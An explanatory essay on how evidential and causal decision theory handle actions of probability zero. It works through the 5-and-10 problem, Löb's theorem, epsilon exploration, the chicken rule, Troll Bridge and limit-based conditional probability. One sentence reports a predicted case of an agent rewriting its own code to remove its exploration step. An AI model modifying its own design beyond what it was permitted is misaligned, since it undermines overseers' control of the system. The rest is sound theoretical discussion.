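# Conditioning on actions of probability zero in decision theory

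## Why an agent must evaluate actions it is certain not to take

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. Evidential decision theory (EDT), one of its two main branches, ranks each action by how well the agent expects things to go given that it takes that action. If the agent is certain it will not take an action, it assigns that action probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives zero divided by zero. Philosophers and game theorists have developed several ways to define the conditional probability in such cases, most of which use limits or infinitesimal numbers.

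### Probability, expected utility and the two theories

A probability here measures an agent's confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional probability measures its confidence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The standard way to compute it is the ratio formula:

P(X given A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Suppose a commuter gives probability 0.3 to rain tomorrow and 0.24 to rain together with a late bus. Her probability for a late bus given rain is 0.24 / 0.3, or 0.8. This calculation discards the dry cases and divides the probabilities of the rainy ones by 0.3 so that they add up to 1. If the probability of rain were zero, the probabilities of the rainy cases would total zero, and no rescaling could make them add up to 1.

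The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. Simple examples can use dollar amounts as utilities. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning 50 dollars has an expected utility of 5.

EDT takes the weights from conditional probabilities:

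EDT value of A = the sum, over outcomes o, of P(o given A) × u(o)

In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam, who gives probability 0.9 to passing if she studies. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to passing if she doesn't, and values a pass at 10 and a free evening at 2. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her and not studying is worth 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7, so she studies.

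Causal decision theory (CDT), the other main branch, uses the probabilities that result when something sets the action from outside and whatever the action does not cause stays as it was:

CDT value of A = the sum, over outcomes o, of P(o given do(A)) × u(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains that the operator changes the action, recomputes everything causally downstream of it and leaves all other variables alone. For example, carrying an umbrella affects whether a commuter gets wet but not whether it rains. If she mostly carries it on wet days, the probability of rain may be 0.6 given that she carries it, against 0.3 overall. A CDT agent in her place uses 0.3 both when it evaluates carrying the umbrella and when it evaluates leaving it at home. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and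 Levinstein, 2024) traces the whole disagreement between EDT and CDT to the probability each assigns to the background circumstances K when evaluating an action A. EDT uses P(K given A), while CDT uses P(K). The two are equal when every correlation between the action and the rest of the world comes from the action's own effects.

### How a rejected action comes to have probability zero

Suppose an agent follows EDT, knows that it does, knows its own beliefs and utilities, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. It must choose between A and B, and A has the higher conditional expected utility. The agent can work out that it will take A, so it gives A probability 1 and B probability 0. Any conjunction of B with an outcome then also has probability 0, so every conditional probability given B is 0/0, and B has no expected utility. But the agent needed B's expected utility to reject B. Pruss (2026)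 derives the problem in this form in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*.

The ratio formula defines P(X given A) as P(X and A) / P(A), which is 0/0 when P(A) = 0. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(X given A) × P(A) = P(X and A). If P(A) = 0 and we write r for P(X given A), this becomes r × 0 = 0, which is true for every number r. The ordinary rules of probability therefore do not constrain what an agent expects to follow from an action it is certain not to take.

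In their formula for EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention of leaving actions of probability zero out of the comparison. As they point out, if an agent is choosing between 1 dollar and 100 dollars and is certain it will take the 1 dollar, it considers only that action and takes it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made the general point in 1977 that sufficiently extreme prior beliefs about its own choice can make an EDT agent take any action, whatever else it knows about the world.

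Pruss first thought that real agents might never be in this position, because they are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing B by mistake, so P(B) is never quite zero. He is dissatisfied with this reply for two reasons. First, someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may well have no chance of choosing the torture, and it would be odd if that made choosing the donut impossible to justify. Second, people usually read Good's Theorem as showing that, under certain independence conditions, more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. This is false of imperfect agents, who may handle the extra information badly. The theorem therefore needs a perfectly rational agent that is certain to maximise expected utility, and for that agent the rejected action has no defined value. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem for imperfect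 agents that approach perfection, but he would prefer not to have to.

A different reply denies that a deliberating agent has these probabilities. Gilboa, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, recommends that formal accounts of choice avoid assuming that agents know their own choices. Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1, and others that it gives them no probabilities at all. The debate depends partly on what certainty means. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes probability 1 from absolute certainty. For example, the share of heads in an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses converges to one half with probability 1, but sequences in which it doesn't remain serious possibilities. Given that distinction, an action can have probability zero and still be open to the agent, though the ratio formula still leaves probabilities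 conditional on that action undefined.

The ban on self-prediction is somewhat plausible for human beings. It is harder to defend for a deterministic program that can read its own source code, because the program's choice follows from things it already knows, and the ban would have to stop it from drawing a valid inference. Much of the discussion therefore concerns idealised agents of this kind.

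### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The choice should be trivial, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses it to show how self-knowledge can interfere with choosing well.

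Taylor (2018), in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, describes the problem of choosing between $5 and $10 in terms of probability. The universe is deterministic, the agent knows its own source code, and its model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability 0, so conditioning on it gives a meaningless result. If that result happens to make the $10 look worse, the agent takes the $5, as its model predicted.

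If the procedure that computes the agent's conditional probabilities can return any value when the condition has probability zero, two combinations of belief and behaviour are each internally consistent. In the table, this arbitrary value is 0 in both cases.

| | "Always take 10" | "Always take 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of taking the 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility given taking the 10 | 10 | 0/0, procedure returns 0 |
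| Expected utility given taking the 5 | 0/0, procedure returns 0 | 5 |
| Choice | the 10 | the 5 |
| Prediction of own choice | correct | correct |

The ratio formula cannot expose any error by the agent in the right-hand column. The agent correctly predicts what it will do and what it will get. Its belief about taking the 10 is absurd, but it never takes the 10, so it never gets evidence against that belief. The agent in the left-hand column has an equally absurd belief about taking the 5, but this does not reduce what it gets.

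"Always take 5" is consistent only if the procedure returns an arbitrary value below 5 for the 10-dollar bill. If it returned 8, the agent would take that bill and so refute its own prediction. "Always take 10" is consistent with any value below 10 for the 5-dollar bill, including the true value of 5. So only the good solution is compatible with correct values for both bills, but the ratio formula gives no reason to favor correct values here.

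Demski and Garrabrant also describe a version with proofs in place of probabilities, in which the agent can take the wrong bill. Their agent is a program that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One such statement is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If this statement had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part is always true. So the agent can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", one can also prove S. The statement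 therefore does have a proof. An agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5, while one that stops before finding any such proof takes the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since the program takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. If a program instead looked for any proof about which action leads to which utility, and then took the better action, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. The fault matches the one in the table. A false condition in logic, like a condition of probability zero, permits any conclusion about what follows from it.

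### Beliefs and choice as a fixed point

Taylor gives a second form of the problem, which does not assume that the agent is already certain what it will do. A fully Bayesian EDT agent would construct all the possible worlds, give each a probability, and then condition on taking a particular action. But those worlds contain the agent itself, running this same calculation. The agent must know the calculation's result before it can work out what happens in any of them, so without some further rule the process never stops.

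The natural further rule is to look for beliefs and a choice that are consistent with each other. In the case of the two bills, let p be the probability the agent assigns to taking the 10, and let f(p) be the probability that it actually takes the 10 given that belief. An agent with accurate self-knowledge satisfies p = f(p), so p is a fixed point of f. There are three cases.

- If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio formula works for both bills. The probability of getting 10 dollars given taking the 10 is p/p = 1, so the values are 10 and 5, and the agent takes the 10. Hence f(p) = 1, which differs from p, and there is no fixed point in this range.
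- If p = 1, the 10 has a value of 10 and the 5 has an arbitrary value r. The agent takes the 10 whenever r is below 10, and p = 1 is then a fixed point.
- If p = 0, the 5 has a value of 5 and the 10 has an arbitrary value s. The agent takes the 5 whenever s is below 5, and p = 0 is then a fixed point too.

The bad solution depends entirely on what happens when p is exactly zero. If p is one in a million instead, the value of the 10 is exactly 10. Taylor calls the bad equilibrium extremely unstable for this reason, and two kinds of repair are based on this observation. In epsilon exploration, the agent takes random actions with some small probability. Taylor's own conditional oracles use limits to avoid the need for actual randomness.

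Requiring a fixed point is not enough. Taylor considers an agent that finds its fixed point with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. If the oracle may answer arbitrarily about conditions of probability zero (Taylor believed this was the most natural set-up but had not checked), then more than one oracle meets the requirements, and both columns of the table are possible again. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the same gap. Their formula for EDT takes the agent's beliefs as an input, but those beliefs may have to include probabilities for the formula's own output.

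Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) compares loops in decision situations with the self-reference that produces paradoxes about truth, and argues on grounds of coherence for a principle of acyclicity. The 5-and-10 problem resembles the sentence "this sentence is true", which one can consistently count as true or as false. In both cases, there is no reason to pick one solution over the other.

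### What causal decision theory does instead

A CDT agent has no such difficulty with the two bills. To value taking the $10 bill, it sets its action to taking that bill and works out the effects, without dividing by P(A). The value is 10 dollars whatever the agent expected to do. In the notation above, f(p) = 1 for every p, including zero, so the only accurate belief is p = 1.

The infinite loop also disappears, at least in simple problems. The worlds that a CDT agent considers also contain a copy of its algorithm, but the intervention overrides the copy's output. As Taylor points out, the agent can then leave the copy out of its model if running the algorithm has no other effect on the world and nobody in the problem is predicting what it will do. Taylor offered this as an argument for CDT that *EDT vs CDT* (Christiano, 2018) had not mentioned. Eleven days after that post, *EDT vs CDT 2*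 (Christiano, 2018) described conditioning on the impossible as an important argument for CDT that Christiano had omitted.

This requires CDT to suppose something strange. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together settle that the agent takes the 10. If the agent takes the 5 and the past is unchanged, a physical law must have failed. Taylor worries that such a failure could have important consequences besides the choice of bill. The supposition may be even stranger for a program. If the program's output follows from its source code, a different output contradicts logic, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

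The broken law determines what CDT permits in a case devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, even if it seems safe to ignore when choosing between two bills. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) sets out the case in detail. A scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws L is true. She must either endorse or deny L in the conclusion of a paper, and she cares only about being right. Clearly she should endorse it. Suppose L is true and she endorses it. On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, the nearest world in which she denies L has the same past up to a small miracle just before her choice. The miracle violates L, so her denial is correct in that world. Now suppose instead that she denies L, and that endorsing it would have been correct. Then L holds in the nearest world where she endorses it, and that world shares its past with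 the actual one. Because L is deterministic, she would also have endorsed it in the actual world if L held there. She did not, so L is actually false and her denial is correct. Either way, if endorsing L would be correct, denying it would be correct too. Denying L is therefore at least as likely to be correct, and CDT permits it however confident she is in L.

Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard account of counterfactuals and think CDT is defensible with a better one. If the scientist treats the truth or falsity of L as a background fact beyond her influence, the value of endorsing L is her probability for L, and she endorses L. One of their two justifications for this uses impossible worlds, in which the laws and the past determine that she endorses L but she denies it anyway. This repair seems workable. It also means a CDT agent can have a well-defined value for the action it will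 not take only because someone has specified how to reason about a situation that could not arise.

EDT instead keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. *Decisions are not about changing the world* quotes a passage from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, in which he says that deliberating agents should take themselves to be choosing between worlds that differ over the past as well as the future. A different action is then evidence of a different past, usually in microscopic details that matter to nobody. This works as long as the agent doesn't know those details. An agent that knows enough about the laws and itself to predict its choice assigns probability zero to worlds where it does something else. The division by zero therefore requires self-knowledge as well as determinism or something like it.

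In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Ahmed's cases favour EDT and that other well-known cases favour CDT. He proposes that an agent use EDT when it evaluates an option on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its action. A self-knowing agent could be certain of its choice in just that situation, so if Kment is right, it is hard to escape the problem of probability zero by switching to CDT.

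### Newcomb's problem is a different dispute

Newcomb's problem, the best-known case where EDT and CDT disagree, involves no division by zero. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

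Suppose the agent is unsure what it will do, so both conditional probabilities are defined. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. Taking one box has an EDT value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and taking both has a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its action cannot alter the contents, uses the same probability of a full box for both options, and finds that taking both is better by 1,000 dollars. The two agents can agree on every conditional probability but disagree about whether to use them to evaluate the actions.

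The two-bill problem, by contrast, has no predictor, and EDT and CDT assign the same values, 10 and 5, whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. They differ only when the conditional probability is undefined. The same difficulty can arise in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent takes one box unless it initially assigns probability 1 to taking both. In that case it cannot condition on taking one box, and it takes both.

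## Keeping every action's probability above zero

The bad solution to the 5-and-10 problem exists only if the agent assigns a probability of exactly zero to taking the 10-dollar bill. An obvious response is to keep every action's probability above zero. The agent could do this by occasionally acting at random, allowing for its own mistakes, or counting itself as undecided until it has finished deliberating. Some philosophers would instead deny that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its own options.

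### Acting at random

An agent that uses epsilon exploration with epsilon at 0.01 acts at random 1% of the time and otherwise takes the action it ranks highest. If it picks each of the two bills half the time when it explores, it still takes the lower-ranked bill with probability 0.005.

Suppose the agent expects to prefer the 5. Its conditional values are:

EDT value of taking the 10 = (0.005 × 10) / 0.005 = 10

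EDT value of taking the 5 = (0.995 × 5) / 0.995 = 5

So the agent prefers the 10, and its expectation is wrong. If it expects to prefer the 10, the values are again 10 and 5, and the expectation is right. The only accurate belief is that it takes the 10 with probability 0.995.

The agent now gets 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 5 = 9.975 dollars on average, so exploration costs it 2.5 cents per choice. That seems acceptable in exchange for a well-defined comparison, but the loss depends on how bad the rejected action is. If an agent with the same epsilon makes 1,000 decisions, each between a sensible action and a disastrous one, it has a 99.3% chance of taking a disastrous action at least once. *Musings on Exploration*, a polemical post against exploration steps, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with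 random bits. If some actions have catastrophic, irreversible consequences, an agent that never stops exploring is certain to take one eventually.

Lowering epsilon makes disasters rarer but requires the agent to have more accurate beliefs. Suppose its probability for "I take the 10 and get 10 dollars" may be off by 0.001. If it takes the 10 half the time, this error changes its estimate of the 10's value by only 2 cents. If epsilon is 0.003 and the agent takes the 10 only by exploring, the true probability is 0.0015, but the agent's estimate may be as low as 0.0005. The agent then values the 10 at 0.0005 × 10 / 0.0015, or about 3.33 dollars, and takes the 5. An agent with limited computing power therefore has trouble with both very improbable and impossible actions.

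Garrabrant describes a different drawback in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It runs a market in which simple programs called traders bet on the statements. Garrabrant considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose repeatedly between the two bills. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the 10. The agent relies on the market's probabilities, so it takes the 5. The bet was conditional on taking the 10, so the market cancels it, and the trader can make the same bet every time without losing money.

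Exploration ends this, because the agent sometimes takes the 10 and the trader has to pay. But the agent can now take a bill in two ways, by ranking it highest or by exploring, and the results may differ. Let c be the probability that it takes A because it ranks A highest, and e the probability that it takes A by exploring. Then:

EDT value of A = (c × value of A when chosen + e × value of A when explored) / (c + e)

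If the agent always ranks A below another action, c is zero and the formula reduces to the value of A when explored, however small e is. This makes no difference in the example with the two bills, because a 10-dollar bill is worth the same no matter why the agent takes it.

Exploration does make a difference when someone is predicting the agent. Garrabrant's example rewards the agent for taking the 10-dollar bill, but rewards it much more if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it cannot tell when the agent is about to explore. For illustration, suppose the agent receives the face value of its bill plus 100 dollars times the predictor's probability that it takes the 5. If the agent nearly always takes the 5, the bonus is 99.50 dollars whichever bill it takes that round. It usually gets 104.50 dollars, but gets 109.50 when it explores by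 taking the 10, so it learns to prefer the 10. The predictor then comes to expect the 10, the bonus drops to 50 cents, and the agent ends up with 10.50 dollars.

For the same reason, Garrabrant's agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the agent starts by cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and get good results, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and stops cooperating too.

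### Exploring in order to learn

Exploration is valued in machine learning largely because of bandit problems, in which an agent plays a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose machine A always pays 5, and machine B pays either 10 every time or nothing every time. The agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to B paying 10. With one pull, the agent should choose A, since B is worth only 3 on average. With ten pulls, it should try B first. It gets 100 if B pays 10, and 45 if B pays nothing and it plays A for the other nine pulls. The average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5, compared with 50 for playing A every time.

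Here the agent explores because it expects to use what it learns, and it doesn't need to act at random to do so. *Musings on Exploration* recommends exploring only when the agent believes that the action won't have irreversible results and that the information will be worth more than the temporary loss. An agent that chooses once between two bills has no later rounds in which to use the information, and it already knows what a 10-dollar bill is worth. It explores only to keep each action's probability above zero, so that conditional probabilities are defined.

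Demski's scary door problem makes the difference clearer. An agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a certain red colour conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. It can learn almost nothing about this without opening such a door, and if the doors were safe, it would sometimes have good reason to open one. An epsilon-exploring agent will open a red door sooner or later, and will either learn that the doors are safe or destroy the universe. An agent that never opens one may miss out on something useful. The agent has to judge from its prior beliefs whether the risk is worth taking, because no way of handling conditional probabilities can replace the missing evidence.

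If exploration were the only way to give a rejected action a value, an agent would have to treat the two bills the same way as the red doors. Demski thinks these are different sorts of problem, which seems right. An agent should be able to refuse to open a red door and still reliably take the 10 dollars.

One reply to *Musings on Exploration* defends exploration even for single choices. An agent that reasons with a logical inductor can learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, whose behaviour it can compute. Each agent then takes only a small risk of a fatal experiment, and few suffer one. The author answered that the standard design still explores infinitely often, and that learning from other agents would not make it explore less.

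The post also predicts that an agent with an exploration step would rewrite itself to remove the step. Another reply doubts this, because an agent has a reason to keep the step if it recognises that it needs it to reason about its alternatives.

### Mistakes and Good's theorem

People don't need to add randomness on purpose, because they make mistakes anyway. Pruss leaves open whether his case of the donut and the year of torture refutes this reply. A defender can say the chance of choosing the torture is one in a trillion rather than zero, which is enough for the ratio formula to apply.

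However, the formula then gives the value of taking the action by mistake. A year of torture is just as bad if one chooses it by accident, but in other cases the outcome depends on whether the action is deliberate. Suppose a surgeon can make either of two cuts. If her hand is steady, the operation succeeds 90% of the time with cut A and 95% of the time with cut B. She intends to make cut A and would make cut B only if her hand slipped, in which case the operation succeeds 30% of the time. Her probability of success given cut B is therefore 0.3, which is well defined but is the wrong number for deciding whether to make cut B deliberately. If she uses it, she will go on intending cut A, although she would do better to choose cut B.

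Pruss's other objection concerns Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose an agent can make a free observation before it chooses, with possible results E1 to En. Write V(a, Ei) for the expected utility of action a given result Ei. Making the observation must not change what the actions lead to or how likely the results are. The theorem compares two quantities:

value of choosing now = the maximum, over actions a, of the sum over i of P(Ei) × V(a, Ei)

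value of observing first = the sum over i of P(Ei) × (the maximum, over actions a, of V(a, Ei))

Observing first never has lower value than choosing now, because the agent can then choose the best action for each result instead of using the same action for every result.

For example, a farmer can harvest today for a profit of 60, or wait. Waiting brings 100 if the weather stays dry and nothing if there is a storm, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, she harvests and gets 60, since waiting brings 50 on average. With a perfectly reliable forecast, she waits when it will be dry, harvests when a storm is coming, and gets 80 on average.

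The theorem assumes that she uses the forecast properly. If she reads it backwards with probability q, her average is 80 − 50q. At q = 1/2 she averages 55 and would have done better to ignore the forecast. But a farmer who makes no mistakes is certain to wait after a forecast of dry weather, so the ratio formula leaves V(harvest, dry) undefined.

Pruss grants that the theorem is still true as abstract mathematics, since one can stipulate all the values V(a, Ei) and prove the inequality. His suggested restatement for imperfect agents works in the farmer's case, because 80 − 50q approaches 80 as q approaches zero. But this infers the perfect farmer's value from the values for farmers who make mistakes, and in the surgeon's case the same method gives the wrong answer however rarely her hand slips.

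### Unfinished deliberation

Perhaps an agent needs neither random actions nor mistakes, because both actions have positive probability until it has worked out which bill it will take. It can find their values, 10 and 5, at this stage and become certain only after deciding on the 10, when it no longer needs a value for taking the 5.

This is a fair description of how people usually decide. It helps less when an agent knows what it will choose before it deliberates, perhaps because it has faced the same choice many times. It also requires uncertainty that standard probability theory excludes. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it knows, so an agent that knows its own code can be uncertain about its choice only if it is uncertain about logic.

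Logical inductors allow for that uncertainty, but Garrabrant's wealthy trader example shows that it may not be enough. The agent can assign a positive probability to taking the 10 and still undervalue it, because it keeps taking the 5 and never tests the trader's bet. A comment on the post points out that a logical inductor would handle this example if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and respected simple logical relations between statements. The problem would remain for an agent that can't prove what its actions lead to and has to learn it from experience.

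One can also require the agent to be uncertain about what it will do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that follow a deterministic policy but must believe that every action has a positive probability, whatever the hidden state of the environment. Everitt, Leike and Hutter call such beliefs "action-positive". They accept that the agent's model will not match reality, and note that the environment contains the agent and might alter its algorithm, causing it to do something it had not planned.

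Such a requirement doesn't determine the small probabilities themselves, which can matter a great deal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of infection. Suppose an agent gives infection a probability of one half and is nearly certain that it won't pet the kitten. If it gives petting a probability of 0.002 when infected and 0.001 when healthy, the probability of infection given petting is 2/3. Swapping these two numbers leaves its beliefs action-positive but lowers the probability of infection given petting to 1/3.

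The agent can also keep itself uncertain by following the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. With the two bills, this removes the bad solution. Let p be the agent's probability for taking the 10. If p = 0, the agent takes the 10 and refutes its belief. If p = 1, the 5 has probability zero, so the agent takes the 5. For any p in between, it compares 10 with 5 and takes the 10. No value of p is therefore perfectly accurate. The agent takes the 10 every time and may be almost certain that it will, but it can't be completely certain. Unlike epsilon exploration, the rule doesn't make the agent take worse actions as long as it never comes into effect.

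### Whether deliberating agents have probabilities for their options

Spohn and Levi both hold that an agent has no probabilities for the options among which it is currently choosing. One argument for this relies on a link between probabilities and bets. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.6, she should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Suppose the agent with the two bills can buy a ticket that pays if it takes the 5. If the ticket pays 1 dollar, it is worthless, since taking the 5 would bring in 6 dollars in total and taking the 10 brings in 10. If the ticket pays 100 dollars, it is worth up to 95, since the agent can take the 5 and collect 105 dollars instead of 10. The fair price is 0% of the prize in one case and 95% in the other, so no single probability fits both. The price depends on what the agent could do with the ticket,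 not on how likely it thinks it is to take the 5.

A related argument holds that an agent's probabilities for its own actions would be useless. An agent deciding whether to take the 5 needs to know what would happen if it did, and its confidence that it will is irrelevant. Levi also thinks that an agent cannot regard an option as open if it is certain it won't take it.

Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek have defended probabilities for one's own options. A natural reply to the betting argument is that the ticket changes the choice the agent faces, so we can learn little from the price about what the agent believed before the offer. Many beliefs are hard to measure with bets, and we don't usually conclude that people lack them.

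Other beliefs can also force an agent to have such a probability. Take the version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and let p be the agent's probability for taking only the opaque box. By the ordinary rules of probability:

P(opaque box is full) = 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

If the agent assigns probability 0.745 to the box being full, then p must be 0.75. An agent with no value for p must therefore give up either its opinion about the box or its opinion about the predictor's reliability. Giving up its opinion about the box would be awkward for CDT too, which uses the agent's probability that the box is full.

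Even if Spohn and Levi are right, EDT cannot use the ratio formula. The formula divides by P(A), and on their view the agent has no P(A) for any of its options. EDT would need conditional probabilities that are not defined from unconditional ones. Theories of such probabilities exist, but they also cover actions of probability zero, so an agent that uses one can evaluate its options without the ban on self-prediction.

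### Troll Bridge

The surgeon's problem becomes much worse if somebody deliberately punishes unusual ways of taking an action. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *Musings on Exploration* describes a version in which the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0.

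Suppose the agent explores with probability epsilon and then crosses half the time. If it otherwise stays put, it crosses with probability epsilon/2, and the bridge blows up every time:

EDT value of crossing = (epsilon/2 × 0) / (epsilon/2) = 0

This is less than 0.5, so the agent is right to stay put given its beliefs, which are accurate. If the agent instead crosses whenever it isn't exploring, it crosses safely with probability 1 − epsilon and disastrously with probability epsilon/2, so the value of crossing is (1 − epsilon) / (1 − epsilon/2). The table gives both values for several choices of epsilon.

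| Epsilon | Value of crossing, for an agent that normally stays | Value of crossing, for an agent that normally crosses | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |

An agent with either habit has reason to keep it. In the problem with the two bills, any positive probability of taking the 10 eliminated the bad solution, but here the bad solution survives at every positive epsilon. In that solution, the value of crossing stays at 0 as epsilon shrinks, so its limit is also 0. With epsilon at 0.01, the agent that normally stays gets about 0.50 on average, and the one that normally crosses gets about 0.99.

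It isn't clear how much this should count against exploration. *Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. For instance, if an agent deliberately overestimates the value of untried actions, the troll can wait for the overestimate to take effect. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll struck whenever she thought "I feel like doing something unusual". The post makes a tentative exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. After a reader objected that this is still randomisation, the author agreed that a troll could target a variant of it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also treats it as merely unfair when a troll punishes a simple learning agent for exploring. Such an agent can do well if it starts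 out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

Sam Eisenstat found a version in which confidence doesn't help, and Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. A safe crossing is now worth 10, staying put 0, and an explosion −10. The agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and stays put if it gives staying put probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays put if there is a tie. It gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero.

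The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I didn't do so because crossing had the higher expected utility, since by step 1 I expect −10 from it. So I must have given crossing probability zero.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. Therefore, if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10.

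Löb's theorem, which produced the bad proof in the 5-and-10 problem, now gives the agent a proof that crossing leads to −10, so it stays put. If it could weigh the risk, it would surely cross. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that its logic is consistent and that the chicken rule will therefore not take effect. Crossing would then be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the proof makes the agent certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it would stay put even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10.

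An agent that explores still concludes that it should not cross. In Demski's version, the agent explores with a small probability, and the troll punishes exploration as well. The same proof works, because an agent that expects −10 from crossing would cross only when exploring or when the chicken rule forces it to, and the troll punishes both. An exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on almost every round, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

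Demski sees a dilemma. An agent without the chicken rule or something similar can find spurious proofs against good actions, and such proofs are much more common than trolls, but adding the rule leaves the agent open to the argument above. A better account of what would happen if a program gave a different output might help, but Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to one such proposal. The problem may also be too hard to solve, in which case agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

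One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player judges a move by working out what would follow if she kept playing sensibly. If she instead took the move as a sign that she had lost her mind, she would expect to blunder for the rest of the game and would reject the move even if it was the best one. Demski would like to exclude this kind of inference when an agent evaluates its actions, but doesn't think this would lead the agent to cross the bridge.

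## Conditional probability as a limit

Each method in the previous section changes what the agent does or believes, by making it act at random, allow for slips, or refuse to be certain of its choice. With the limit definition of conditional probability, an agent can be certain that it won't take an action, and never take it, but still give the action a value. It calculates the value from distributions close to its own in which the action has a small positive probability.

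### The definition

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, each of which specifies what the agent does and what happens. Let P be the agent's probability distribution over them. A distribution is fully mixed if it gives every one of these possibilities a positive probability. Take a sequence of fully mixed distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that converges to P, so that for each possibility w, Pₙ(w) approaches P(w) as n grows. Then:

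P(X given A) = the limit, as n grows, of Pₙ(X and A) / Pₙ(A)

Every ratio on the right exists, because Pₙ(A) is positive for every n. (For some sequences the ratios never settle down, and then there is no limit.)

If P(A) is positive, the result matches the ratio formula, since the top of the fraction approaches P(X and A) and the bottom approaches P(A). If P(A) is zero, both approach zero, but their ratio may still have a limit. For example, 3/n divided by 4/n is 3/4 for every n.

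The limits also obey the ordinary rules of probability. For a fixed A, the probabilities given A add up to 1 under every Pₙ, so their limits do too. Anything that follows logically from A has probability 1 given A. A procedure that assigns arbitrary numbers when the condition has probability zero may violate either rule.

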